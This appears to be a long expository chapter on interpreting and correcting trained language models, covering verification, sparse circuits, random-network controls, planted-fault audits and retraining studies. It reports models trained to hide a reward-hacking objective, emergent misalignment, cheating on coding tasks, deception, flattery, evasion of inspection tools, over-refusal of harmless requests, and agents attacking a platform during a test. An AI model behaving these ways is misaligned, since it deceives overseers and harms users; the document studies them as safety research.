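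"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs across the compilers it tested. The errors in CompCert were outside what Leroy and his colleagues had proved. Some were in the front end, which translated C into the simplified form where the proof began. Others arose because the proof relied on a description of one processor that left out a limit on the size of a number in an instruction. The proof was valid for the processor as described, but the compiler could produce instructions that didn't exist on the real one. The next program in the chain rejected those instructions.

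Yang and colleagues found errors in the optimisation stages of every compiler they tested except CompCert, where those stages had been proved correct. They then spent about six years of processor time testing a newer version of CompCert and found no program that it compiled wrongly. This is good evidence that the proof worked, and it comes from people who were trying to break the compiler.

A proof can also succeed because its specification is too weak. Suppose a programmer specifies that the averaging function must return a number no smaller than its smallest input and no larger than its largest. The version that divides by 2 fails, because it returns 9 for the inputs 6, 6 and 6. But a function that returns the middle of the three numbers would pass, although it doesn't calculate an average. The proof assistant wouldn't detect this error, because it checks the function only against the specification.

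Cook et al. cite a survey which found that even the largest verification projects covered at most hundreds of thousands of lines and took expert teams several person-years. They describe a more ambitious open programme to prove that Rust's standard library, with about 34,000 functions, never performs an operation whose result the language leaves undefined. The contributors are checking existing code, but programmers wrote most of that code under Rust's rules.

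### Krueger's car and elephant

Most interpretability research starts with a trained network. In *Cars and Elephants*, Krueger (2022) questioned whether this is the right starting point. He compared two ways of getting a safe vehicle. One is to repair a broken-down car by replacing its bad parts. The other is to take a healthy elephant, work out how it functions and tinker with it until its behaviour is safe and predictable.

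The elephant stands for a trained network. The car stands for the approach Krueger associated with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which developers build AI from separate modules and use explicit probability models and formal proofs.

His argument concerns AI with roughly human-level general abilities. If developers could make such a system understandable without making it much less competitive, he reasoned, intelligent behaviour must rest on simple principles that people can recognise. AI researchers already have ideas about some of these principles, and he questioned why extracting them from a network should be easier than building them in deliberately. If no such principles exist, he did not expect interpretability to produce safe and competitive systems either.

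Krueger called the argument "handwavy" and said he had written it in about an hour. He thought interpretability could still be useful as an extra way to detect dangers, even if it missed many of them. He also suspected that people could not fully understand such a system, because concepts such as fairness may have no precise core meaning. Understanding the network alone might not be enough either, because a deployed AI may use resources outside itself, as people write notes to extend their memory.

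Koen Holtman supported him in the comments, comparing a deep neural network to a program written by an amateur who knew nothing about the subject but had carefully adjusted the code until it passed every test. Such a program might be very hard to interpret and could fail badly on inputs outside the tests. Holtman wrote that software engineers concerned with provable safety had long ago stopped trying to prove such code safe after it was written, and instead built programs to be understandable from the start.

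seL4 and CompCert support this view, since their developers designed the code with the proof in mind. But people can build such systems only if they know how to do the task. The alignment researcher John Wentworth objected that AI developers do not have a broken car. He compared their hand-built systems first to toddlers in a car costume making engine noises, and then to the car in *The Flintstones*, which moves because the people inside are running. In his view, nobody yet understands the equivalent of the mechanics and chemistry needed for an engine, and the main reason to study the elephant is to learn them.

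Krueger replied that this would make interpretability harder too, because its tools would have to teach researchers those principles. He added that interpretability researchers usually justify their work differently, as a way to detect deception or other bad behaviour and then withhold the model, build it differently or train the behaviour out.

Wentworth argued more specifically that developers need interpretability to connect each symbol in a system to the right structure in its network. Suppose they build a planning module that they can read perfectly, and train a network to label actions as "safe" for it. The network might learn to apply the label to actions that merely look safe to the people who rated its examples. The developers could then understand every step of the plan and still get a dangerous result. Krueger thought a better theory of training, or experiments, might establish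 the connection instead, and that reverse-engineering had no obvious advantage over engineering.

Ryan Greenblatt, who worked on model internals at Redwood Research, broadly agreed with the argument but thought it applied only to attempts to understand a whole network. He said developers could get some evidence about whether a model is lying without knowing how it chooses between "is" and "was". Krueger considered this almost trivially true and asked how much evidence they would get. He suspected that judging whether a model was lying probably would require understanding how it made that choice. If researchers could separate the two tasks so neatly, he added, developers should also be more hopeful about building AI from modules.

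Greenblatt's reply is the most useful for the inspection loop, because detecting a fault takes less knowledge than designing a replacement. Doctors can recognise a blocked artery without being able to build a brain. But Krueger was right to ask how strong the evidence is, and the small gains from internal tools in AuditBench suggest it can be weak.

Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, suggested that people might be able to recognise the pieces of a network and how they fit together without being able to design and assemble them, in which case training would still be the easier way to get a capable system. Krueger accepted that recognising a circuit might be easier than engineering one, but pointed out that researchers still have to extract circuits from the network. He concluded that pursuing both approaches was probably best. So far, nobody has built a system by hand that approaches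 the general abilities of trained language models.

### Training a network to be readable

Developers can also restrict training so that it produces a more readable network, much as Rust's rules lead programmers to write code that a compiler can check. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues tried this at OpenAI. In an ordinary transformer, the standard design for language models, nearly every weight is in use, so each neuron has many connections. The researchers forced most of the weights to be exactly zero, which left each neuron with only a few connections.

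After every training step, the researchers' program set all but the largest weights to zero. It kept every weight at first and gradually kept fewer, until only about 1 in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. The models learned from Python code, and the researchers tested them on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each.

One task was to end a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that began it. The researchers found that the model did this in two steps:

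1. One neuron responds to either kind of opening mark. Another gives a positive number for a double mark and a negative one for a single mark.
2. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's number to the end of the text, where its sign determines the closing mark.

The circuit has only nine connections. To check it, the researchers froze every part of the model outside the circuit at its average value, and the model could still do the task. When they removed only the circuit, performance collapsed. Across the tasks, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well.

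Understanding another circuit let the researchers predict a failure. The correct way to close a list depends on whether it is inside another list. The model detects this by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the text so far. The researchers reasoned that a long list would dilute the average and cause a mistake, and the full model did fail on longer lists. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

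These results concern very simple behaviour. The researchers chose three circuits that looked simple and interpreted them by hand, which took about a day each. The main parts of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, of which the task uses 9. An inspector looking for a hidden fault would want to know what the other 32 do.

At a given size, a model with fewer nonzero weights is easier to read but worse at predicting text. Enlarging the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves both readability and prediction, but the zeros still take up space. If 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, a model with 10 million nonzero weights has 10 billion weights in all. Gao and colleagues could not keep their models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They describe sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and unlikely ever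 to match the most capable models.

Android's developers faced a much easier choice than an AI company considering sparse training would. They could write new code in Rust while the old code kept working, and their Rust changes went through review faster. The AI company would have to train a new model from scratch and accept a less capable product.

Work in 2026 extended the readability results from whole circuits to single weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found explanations for a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models, but not in ordinary models. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November, still puts the limit at tens of millions of nonzero weights and reports that sparse training needs substantially more computing power than ordinary training.

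Gao and colleagues also tried using a sparse model to explain an existing one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges" that translate between the two models' activations at each layer, so a calculation can start in one model and finish in the other with nearly the same output. The results are preliminary. If the method works at scale, developers could keep their capable model and inspect the sparse one instead, but they would have to check that any fault in the original also appears in the sparse model.

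## What trained networks lack that patients and programs have

Sparse training is too expensive for the most capable models, so people who inspect those models have to work with what ordinary training produces. Programmers and radiologists have more to work with. A program usually has source code that somebody wrote for a purpose. Radiologists know what healthy organs look like, can check their readings against the tissue, and can consult records of many earlier patients with the same finding.

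### Weights as a compiled program

Programmers sometimes have to understand a program, such as a virus, without its source code. They have only the binary, the machine instructions that a compiler produced, without comments or helpful variable names. Working out what the binary does is called reverse engineering. In a 2022 note, Olah matched the parts of reverse engineering to those of a neural network.

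| Compiled program | Neural network | What they have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | Interpretability | Both work backwards from a finished product |
| Binary | Weights | Both stay fixed and determine the response to any input |
| Processor that runs the binary | Architecture | Both carry out the calculation, whatever its purpose |
| Memory | Activations | Both change with each input |
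| Variable, or place in memory | Neuron or feature | Both are the pieces to which a person can give a meaning |

Olah used the comparison with programs to argue that understanding a network is possible at all. A program that adds 5 to a 64-bit number has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs, too many to test, but one line of code describes what happens to all of them. A network's weights are also a finite description, so in principle people could read them in the same way. There are very many weights, but operating systems also have very many instructions, and reverse engineers often manage to understand those eventually.

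A line such as "y = x + 5" means little to someone who doesn't know what x and y stand for. For Olah, finding the network's equivalent of variables is therefore arguably the central task, but this is also where the comparison with programs is weakest. Most bytes in a computer's memory represent a single thing, partly because processors are built to handle whole bytes. Networks also tend to give a feature its own neuron, because each neuron applies its simple function separately, but many neurons help represent several unrelated concepts.

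In the toy example from Astral Codex Ten, neurons 1 and 2 together represent "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". A programmer who finds a 3 in a program's count variable knows what it means, but a researcher who finds neuron 1 active knows only that the text may be about a cat or a chair. All three neurons are active when the text mentions a cat and a chair, and also when it mentions a cat and bread, so the researcher has to tell the two cases apart by how strongly each neuron responds.

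Sparse autoencoders are meant to undo this mixing, but researchers must first decide what counts as a feature, which Olah admits is surprisingly hard. Limiting features to things people can describe excludes any concept that people lack, while allowing any function of the input would include arbitrary mixtures such as "car or cat". Olah prefers to define features as the independent units into which a network's activations break up, though he concedes that this definition is fuzzier.

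Reverse engineering a network as if it were a compiled program depends on the network having units that correspond to variables. Reverse engineers can usually be confident that a binary's source code had sensible variables, because a person wrote it and had to keep track of them. Training does not require a network to have such units, and only some of its activations may divide neatly into them. Olah calls the prospect of understanding a program without coherent variables "terrifying".

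### No agreed picture of a healthy model

Anatomists had dissected and drawn normal organs for centuries before the first X-ray, so radiologists knew roughly what they ought to see. They can also find out when they are wrong. If a radiologist thinks a shadow on the lung is cancer, a surgeon can take a sample and a pathologist can examine the cells. After a death, an autopsy may reveal what the scans missed.

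A useful measurement depends heavily on independent knowledge of what is being measured. Researchers anchored the centiloid scale for amyloid, for example, with scans of healthy people and of patients. Others scanned people near the end of their lives and compared the images with the plaques that pathologists found at autopsy. A similar scale for deception in AI models would need models known to be honest at one end and models known to be deceptive at the other.

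Developers can create a known example of a deceptive model by training one to lie. A known example of an honest model is much harder to create, because tests cover only a tiny share of the situations a model may meet, and a model that is honest in every test may still deceive someone in another situation. Developers would also have to agree on when comforting someone becomes flattery, which no measurement of the model's activations can settle.

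A reference has to show both what a typical healthy case looks like and how much healthy cases vary. Doctors know that a worn spinal disc can be normal, but nobody knows what is normal for features for lying or power-seeking in a trained network. Jeong found it hard to choose a standard even for three small models.

Model diffing uses the previous version of a model as the reference. But that version isn't necessarily healthy, and the comparison won't show a fault that both versions share.

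Trained networks also have no obvious equivalent of a biopsy, which is more reliable than a scan because the pathologist sees the cells directly. Interpretability researchers can already read every weight and activation, so they have no more direct observation to make. They have to check their interpretations against the model's behaviour, records of its training, or experiments such as activation patching. Behaviour is an awkward check for deception, because the main reason to look inside the model is that a deceptive one might behave well.

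### A dead salmon in the scanner

Brain researchers face a similar problem with functional MRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen in thousands of small blocks of the brain, called voxels. They can rarely open a healthy person's skull to check what a bright patch on the scan means. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) tested the method on a dead salmon, which had no mental activity to detect.

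Researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge what each person was feeling. They then looked for voxels whose signal differed between the photographs and rest. Out of 8,064 voxels, 16 passed a common threshold for statistical significance, p < 0.001, and several formed a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity.

At a threshold of 0.001, pure noise passes about once in a thousand tests, so about eight of the 8,064 voxels tested would pass by chance, as would about 130 of the 130,000 in a typical human scan. Neighbouring voxels also tend to have similar signals, partly because the software smooths the image, so false positives often appear in clusters, which makes them look more convincing. When Bennett and colleagues applied two standard corrections for the number of tests, no active voxels remained, even at a lenient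 setting.

All the major software packages already included these corrections, but many researchers didn't use them. In the journal version of the paper, Bennett and colleagues counted the brain-scan studies that five journals published in 2008, and their figures add up to 347 corrected studies out of 490, or about 71 per cent. At a conference poster session, only 9 of 42 researchers had corrected their results. Bennett and colleagues suspected that the others didn't want to risk losing their findings, since a stricter threshold also removes some real effects. In Science News' *Trawling the brain*, the neuroscientist Nancy Kanwisher called it a "dirty little secret" that many published findings in her field were unlikely to replicate.

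### Good explanations of random networks

A network with random weights is the AI equivalent of the dead salmon whose fMRI scan appeared to show brain activity. It has the architecture of a language model but has learned nothing, so any learned concepts a method finds in it are false positives.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, gave sparse autoencoders this test. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and prepared each model in five versions:

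- the ordinary trained model
- a copy in which random numbers replaced all the weights
- a copy with random weights that kept the trained embeddings, the numbers that represent each token
- the model as it was before training began
- a control, in which the trained model received fresh random numbers every time a token appeared, so that no token had a consistent meaning

They trained autoencoders on each version and sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A larger language model read passages in which a feature was active and described what the feature responds to. It then used that description to judge whether the tokens marked in a passage were the ones that activate the feature. More accurate judgments gave a higher score. Researchers commonly use such scores as a sign that an autoencoder has found meaningful features.

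In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control did little better than chance. On most other standard measures of an autoencoder's quality, the trained and random versions were also much closer to each other than either was to the control.

The descriptions of the random networks may have been correct. A random network still turns the word "Tuesday" into similar numbers each time, so an autoencoder can find an easily described feature that responds to it. Heap and colleagues found that features in the random networks usually responded to one token or a few. In the trained model, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as we would expect of more abstract concepts. The usual score doesn't measure this effect of training.

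In earlier work, Bricken and colleagues found in 2023 that such scores clearly separated trained single-layer networks from random ones, and Karvonen and colleagues found that autoencoders extracted much more from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues also saw lower scores for random versions of their smallest models, but the gap narrowed as model size increased. They consider the scores useful but insufficient. Even if one of Anthropic's 30 million features has a clear description, it may therefore reveal little about what the model learned to do.

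Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, list similar results for most of the field's methods, including some that rely on causal experiments. They propose that researchers run the same analysis on many random copies of a network and count how many do at least as well as the trained one. If k of B random copies do, then:

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

With 100 random copies, of which 4 match the trained network, p is 5/101, or about 0.05.

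Probes are simple programs trained to predict some property from a network's activations. In one test, probes had to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using the activations of BERT, an older language model. They did much better than guessing at every layer of the trained model, but at no layer were their results statistically distinguishable from those on 100 random copies of it. Without that comparison, researchers might have taken the probes' success as evidence that BERT had learned to recognise sentiment. Words such as "awful" remain recognisable after passing through random layers, and the probe can learn for itself that they are negative.

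Other properties partly passed the test. Probes for parts of speech did better than probes on the random copies only in BERT's middle layers. Probes that predicted the latitude and longitude of places from a small Pythia model did fairly well using its trained embeddings alone. They did clearly better using its final layers than using random layers added to the same embeddings. Comparing these probes only with guessing would have overstated what the later layers contributed.

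AI researchers are better placed than neuroscientists to run such checks, because they can make as many random copies of a network as they need to serve as the dead salmon. Twenty copies are enough to reach the usual 5 per cent significance threshold. But the test rules out only one kind of mistake, and Méloux and colleagues think the more serious problem is that several incompatible explanations may fit the same network.

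In one example, a network's input X is either 0 or 1. Two parts of the network, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. To find the responsible circuit, a researcher switches off everything outside a candidate circuit and checks whether the output stays the same.

| What the researcher keeps | Output when X = 0 | Output when X = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 | 1 |
| Only A | 0 | 1 |
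| Only B | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

One researcher could report that A produces the output and another that B does, and both explanations would pass the test. Choosing the simpler explanation doesn't help, since the two are equally simple. The researchers could settle it by forcing A to be 1 while X is 0, then doing the same with B. The output becomes 1 each time, so both parts affect the output. The right experiment is obvious here, but nobody knows it in advance in a large network, where the backup may work only in some contexts. A developer who removed A to fix a fault, without knowing about B, would leave the fault in place.

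### Neuroscience on a chip

Testing a method on random networks shows whether it finds things that aren't there. To test whether it also detects real structure, researchers need a system whose workings they already know. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, used the chip in an early Atari games console. Others had photographed the chip, mapped its 3,510 transistors and written a simulation accurate enough to run games. Jonas and Kording treated the simulated chip as a brain and three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as its behaviour.

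"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" began with lesion studies, in which neuroscientists examine what an animal or a patient can no longer do after damage to part of the brain. The researchers disabled each of a chip's transistors in turn and checked whether the chip could still start each of three video games. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The other 385 each affected only one or two games, so a neuroscientist might have concluded that some transistors were specific to Donkey Kong. But the transistors help carry out simple steps such as adding two digits, and Donkey Kong needed a step that the other games did not.

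Jonas and Kording then tried other standard methods. They found transistors whose activity closely followed the brightness of the last pixel displayed, although none of the five they examined had any direct role in setting it. A statistical method for tracing influence between regions found some real connections and missed others. When they reduced the activity of all 3,510 transistors to six patterns, some matched the chip's clock and its signal for reading or writing memory, but finding these signals doesn't explain how the chip computes. None of the methods produced the explanation an electrical engineering student would give, which describes the chip's registers, its adder and its cycle of fetching and carrying out instructions.

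Jonas and Kording agree that we should be careful about generalising from a chip to a brain, but point out that the chip ought to be the easier case, because it is small and predictable and they could record and alter every part of it. They also concede that they would have learned more from lesions if the chip had been repeating a single calculation, because starting a game involves many operations at once. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, a parable on the same theme, suggests that lesions can locate a function if the damaged part is large enough to have a function of its own. Its neuropsychologist studies a hundred computers damaged with a hammer and correctly concludes that the video card is necessary for the display.

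Interpretability researchers can answer the first objection by writing prompts that isolate one operation, like the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. But a supposed deception feature could still resemble the Donkey Kong transistor. If developers switch it off, the model might stop deceiving people in their tests while everything else they test still works. They might still have removed a general step that deception needed, and discover only later which other tasks needed it too.

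### Too few cases to learn from

An accurate reading is of limited use until somebody knows what it predicts. Doctors followed very large numbers of patients to learn what finding a thyroid tumour predicts. AI companies have only a few highly capable models, which differ in size, design and training data. A feature found in one company's model may have no exact counterpart in another company's, and developers have seldom left a worrying finding uncorrected to see what the model would do.

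A short calculation shows how little can be learned from a few cases. Suppose that a share q of all models with a certain finding will eventually cause serious harm. The chance that n such models all turn out to be harmless is:

(1 − q)ⁿ

If 20 models with the finding have caused no harm, q could still be as high as 14 per cent, because at that rate there would be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing no harm in 20 models. Developers would need about 300 models with the finding, all without harm, to bring that upper limit down to 1 per cent.

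Each model takes part in millions of conversations, which for some purposes provide a much larger sample than the models themselves. Developers can check whether a feature is more active in conversations where the model lies and, if it is, use the feature as a warning. But the conversations all come from the same weights, so for judging whether the model as a whole is safe, they are more like a million scans of one patient. They also include no examples of a fault that hasn't appeared yet.

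### Models with planted faults

Researchers can partly make up for the lack of cases with known answers by training a fault into a model themselves. They then know what an inspection should find, which neither a model's developers nor its users normally do. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* presents such exercises as a response to the question of whether Anthropic's audit of its model Claude Opus 4 had caught everything.

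The best-known exercise, which Amodei mentioned in his essay, appears in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second network that scores answers, and a language model can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Marks and colleagues invented 52 such mistakes, for instance that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate in them, and trained a language model on documents that described them as real. They then rewarded it for exploiting most of these mistakes and trained it to keep this aim secret. The model also exploited mistakes that they had never rewarded it for exploiting, which suggests that it had acquired a general aim of getting high scores from reward models as well as a set of habits.

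Four teams who knew nothing of this then investigated the model. Three had its weights and training data, and they found the hidden aim. The fourth could only converse with the model and did not find it. Access seems to have helped, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the help came from looking inside the model. The training data included documents that described the mistakes the model was exploiting, and a team could read those without examining the weights.

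Tools that succeed on planted faults may do worse on faults that arise in training, for several reasons. Researchers can plant only the faults they have thought of. The investigators usually know or suspect there is something to find. Planting a fault with a short course of training on one subject may also leave unusually strong traces. Julian Minder and colleagues found in 2025 that such training changes a model's activations even on unrelated text, enough to reveal what the training was about. Mixing ordinary text into the training data made the traces much weaker.

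Given that result, researchers could make the exercises harder by spreading the planted fault through a long course of ordinary training. They could also test tools on older models with unplanted faults that became known only after release, such as ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025. It would be a more realistic test to see whether people who hadn't heard about these faults could use a tool to find them by examining the model's internals. There are still few such faults, and by definition they all eventually showed in behaviour.

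### Proving that a model is not deceptive

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, used to think interpretability was a realistic way to make safeguards for powerful AI highly reliable. The argument is that a deceptive AI can say whatever people want to hear, but faking its internal processes would be much harder. In 2025, writing in a personal capacity, he explained why he had changed his mind. He thought people who made this argument were right that external tests are weak but didn't hold interpretability to the same standard.

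Nanda's main difficulty is with showing that a model has no circuit for deception. Researchers who find such a circuit have evidence that something is wrong and can test it, but if they find none, they may have missed it. To rule it out, they would need to know how much of the model they understand, and Nanda asks whether 90 per cent would be enough, or 99, or 99.99. Current tools explain only part of what a model does. The rest may include a long tail of special cases and half-learned habits. Nanda guesses that deception would be in the tidier part, but he can't be sure. An advanced AI might also learn to arrange its calculations so that the tools can't read them.

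One reader suggested that if researchers understood 99.9 per cent of a model, they could get round this by building a new one from only the parts they understood, leaving out whatever was hidden in the rest. Nanda replied that an explanation can include more than its readers realise. The features may not mean quite what their labels suggest, and the exact strength of each one could carry information nobody has noticed. He added that many parts that each make sense could still do something unexpected in combination. He accepted that the proposal might work with a stricter definition of understanding, but doubted that researchers could meet it.

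Nanda expects no method to be highly reliable against an AI far more intelligent than people, so he recommends combining several imperfect ones, including interpretability. Probes need little enough computation to run on every conversation, and could trigger a slower, more demanding check when they detect something suspicious. Researchers might also use a model's internals to stop it from recognising that it is being tested, which would make tests of its behaviour more informative. When a model does something strange, such as putting a security flaw into important code, researchers could look inside it for possible explanations and check those by other means.

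Inspection adds to the other safeguards only to the extent that it catches faults they miss. Suppose behavioural tests miss 20 out of 100 faulty models and inspection misses 50. If their errors are unrelated, both methods miss only about 10 models. But if the 50 models that inspection misses include all 20 that the tests miss, inspection adds nothing. The two methods may well miss different models because they use different evidence, at least as long as developers haven't trained the models to look good under inspection.

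Another reader thought that Nanda overrated tests that look only at a model's outputs. Companies work much harder to make their products sound friendly and harmless than researchers do with their experimental models. A commercial model's outputs may therefore be a poorer guide to its aims than the experiments suggest, which would make examining its internals more useful. Nanda agreed in principle, and said he had tried to choose output tests that would still work on such models. Nobody can yet say who is right, because checking would require commercial models whose real aims are already known.

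## What inspecting and correcting real models has achieved

Researchers can experiment on trained networks far more freely than doctors can on patients, although the networks lack source code and there is no agreed standard for what a healthy one looks like. Amodei encourages neuroscientists to join the field partly because data is much easier to collect from artificial networks than from brains. Potts (2025) adds in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that these networks ought to be easier to understand than living things because people designed and built them and they are closed and deterministic.

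A developer can save every activation in a model, whereas a neuroscientist can record only a small fraction of the neurons in a living brain. A developer can also copy the model, alter one copy and run both on the same prompt. Because the copies are otherwise identical, the alteration explains any consistent difference between their answers. In a drug trial, the treated and untreated patients are different people, so researchers need many of them to average out their differences. The lecanemab trial took 1,795 people and 18 months to test one drug. In a 2026 project at Anthropic, AI agents proposed 1,601 treatments for misbehaving language models, each limited to about half an hour of training.

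A failed correction usually wastes only computing time, because researchers can delete the damaged copy of the model. But experiments can harm outsiders if the model can reach the internet. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test in the summer of 2026.

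### Treatments that came before diagnosis

Doctors could see amyloid plaques in living patients for nearly two decades before they had a drug that slowed Alzheimer's disease. AI developers, by contrast, could change a model's behaviour before they could inspect its internals. They could fine-tune the model, which means training it further on chosen examples, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that a grader scores highly. Neither method requires knowing which features or circuits produce the behaviour.

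Potts gives the example of ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025. People noticed the problem in the model's behaviour, and OpenAI found the causes through informal analysis. It then corrected them with further training and a new system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. As far as the public knows, nobody traced the flattery to particular weights or activations.

A scan is of little use when doctors can give everyone a cheap, harmless treatment. Fine-tuning is often cheap, so inspection has to offer something more. It might reveal an unknown fault or allow a correction with fewer side effects. The repair studies published since 2025 give some evidence on both.

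### Retraining a model that had turned malicious

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) studied the OpenAI model that began giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects after training on insecure code. Betley and colleagues had discovered this effect, called emergent misalignment. The OpenAI researchers found that training on wrong advice about health, law or car maintenance could also cause it. When they asked a model trained on wrong car advice for ten quick ways to make money, its list began with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

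They measured the fault with 44 prompts and a grader that judged whether the answers were malicious or promoted something illegal or unethical. To find the cause, they used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features:

1. They ran the model on the 44 prompts before and after the bad training, and recorded how much each feature's average activity had risen.
2. They kept the 1,000 features that had risen most.
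3. They strengthened each of these in the original model, and kept the ten that most increased harmful answers.
4. They read texts in which each of the ten was especially active, to work out what it represented.

The feature with the greatest effect was most active in quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona". Several other features were related to sarcasm. The researchers think the model had learned to imitate such characters from its original training text, and that bad advice made it more likely to play one.

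The researchers corrected the model by fine-tuning it on good examples. About 120 examples of secure code reduced the rate of harmful answers to 0.1 per cent, a single ambiguous answer. A similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5 per cent, although the original fault came from code. In broader tests, some kinds of misbehaviour remained above their original level. The model fine-tuned on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one fine-tuned on secure code.

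The researchers did not need the toxic persona feature to choose these examples. They could also suppress harmful answers by weakening the feature, but they had to limit the change so that no more than 10 per cent of the answers became incoherent. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results in four open models. Adjusting a single feature could bring a misaligned model back to nearly its original rate of misbehaviour, or make a sound model misbehave in up to 62 per cent of cases. This makes it less likely that the OpenAI result was peculiar to one model. But a small amount of good data already corrects the fault, so developers gain little from a second way to correct it.

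The feature was more useful as a warning. Wang and colleagues trained models on mixtures of good and bad examples. The toxic persona feature became substantially more active when only 5 per cent of the examples were bad, but the models still gave no harmful answers to the 44 test prompts. Harmful answers began to appear when 25 per cent of the health advice or 75 per cent of the code was bad. The feature also became more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. That model passed the 44-prompt test too, but other tests showed it had become more deceptive.

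The cheating model is better evidence than the models trained on 5 per cent bad data, because it had a fault that the main test missed. It isn't clear that the 5 per cent models had any fault. The researchers saw harmful answers in models trained on more bad data, but did not show that the 5 per cent models would ever have harmed anyone. The warning may have been early, or it may have been like finding a small thyroid tumour that never grows.

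A developer would also have to recognise the warning without knowing what to look for. The researchers repeated the first step using only the training examples, without the 44 prompts. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the 100 that had changed most, a list short enough for a person to read. But the researchers already knew which features mattered. They describe their case as relatively easy because the misbehaviour was known and obvious, and the training was short and narrow.

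### Subtracting a character trait

Anthropic's persona vectors, also published in 2025, build the correction from the internal reading. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes the method. The user names a trait, such as flattery, and describes it in ordinary language. Software then produces answers with and without the trait and compares the model's average activations in the two groups:

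persona vector v = average with the trait − average without it

To suppress the trait, the software adds a negative multiple of this vector to the activations while the model is answering:

new activations = old activations + αv, with α below zero

Suppose a model has only two activations, and they average (3, 1) in flattering answers and (1, 1) in plain ones. The vector is the difference, (2, 0). If α is −0.5, activations of (2.5, 0.4) become (1.5, 0.4), so only the activation associated with flattery changes. A real model has thousands of activations at each layer. The software selects the layer where the vector has the strongest effect on behaviour.

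Developers can use the same vector to check whether a trait is becoming stronger and to compare its strength before and after the correction. They can also add the vector during fine-tuning. The model then doesn't need to move in that direction to fit the training data, so it is less likely to keep the trait when the developers remove the vector. Anthropic's researchers compared this to a vaccine. In their tests on small open models, suppressing a trait after training also lowered scores on a general-knowledge test, while adding the vector during fine-tuning lowered them less.

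This correction depends on the internal reading. However, someone has to name the trait before the software can compute a vector for it, so the method can correct only faults that people already suspect. The two groups of answers must also differ only in that trait. If the flattering answers are longer than the plain ones, the vector may partly represent length.

### Ten faults and 1,601 treatments

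In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested how well the older approach of retraining can correct a model. They chose ten faults that public benchmarks had already identified, including deception, flattery and compliance with jailbreaks, in open models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 then spent up to 48 hours proposing ways to retrain the models, checking how each method scored and trying again.

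The agents worked on three to five benchmarks for each fault. The score on one benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A model that improves from 60 to 70 per cent on a test closes a quarter of the gap to 100 per cent. The researchers combined the shares from each benchmark with a geometric mean, which is zero if any share is zero, so that an agent could not succeed by improving on one test and ignoring the rest.

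A separate trial showed why this precaution was important. Agents saw their score on only one test of prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing. The winning method closed 70.9 per cent of the gap on that test but only 2.0 per cent on a second. On a third, it widened the gap by 11.9 per cent, so the treated model did worse than the untreated one. A developer who had rerun only the first test would have concluded that the treatment had worked.

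When each fault had several benchmarks, the leading methods also improved the models for all ten faults on a further benchmark that the agents had never seen. In another check, an AI auditor invented new situations, and an AI judge scored the model's worst behaviour from 1 to 10 (worst). The treated model scored better on almost every fault. The score fell from 8.7 to 2.1 for prompt injection but only from 7.5 to 5.7 for deception, so the treated model still deceived people fairly often or fairly seriously.

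As a side effect, the treatments for all ten faults made the models worse at following precise instructions, by 9.5 to 12.0 percentage points for five of the faults. The researchers had set a limit on lost ability, but their tests were too small to detect a loss of less than about 11 to 13 points. In a longer experiment on a model with 32 billion parameters, the researchers rejected 73 of the 340 versions that the agents produced, 69 of them at least partly because the model refused too many harmless requests. The version with the highest safety score was one of these.

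Most of the methods did not use the models' internals, but 24 per cent used activation steering, which strengthens or weakens a direction in the activations, as the persona vectors method does. In the winning method for flattery, which was one of these, the agent found a direction associated with giving in to the user, steered a copy of the model away from that direction as it answered, and trained the original to imitate the copy.

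Chen and colleagues then repeated the flattery experiment but forbade some of the methods, which gives a rough idea of how much the steering contributed.

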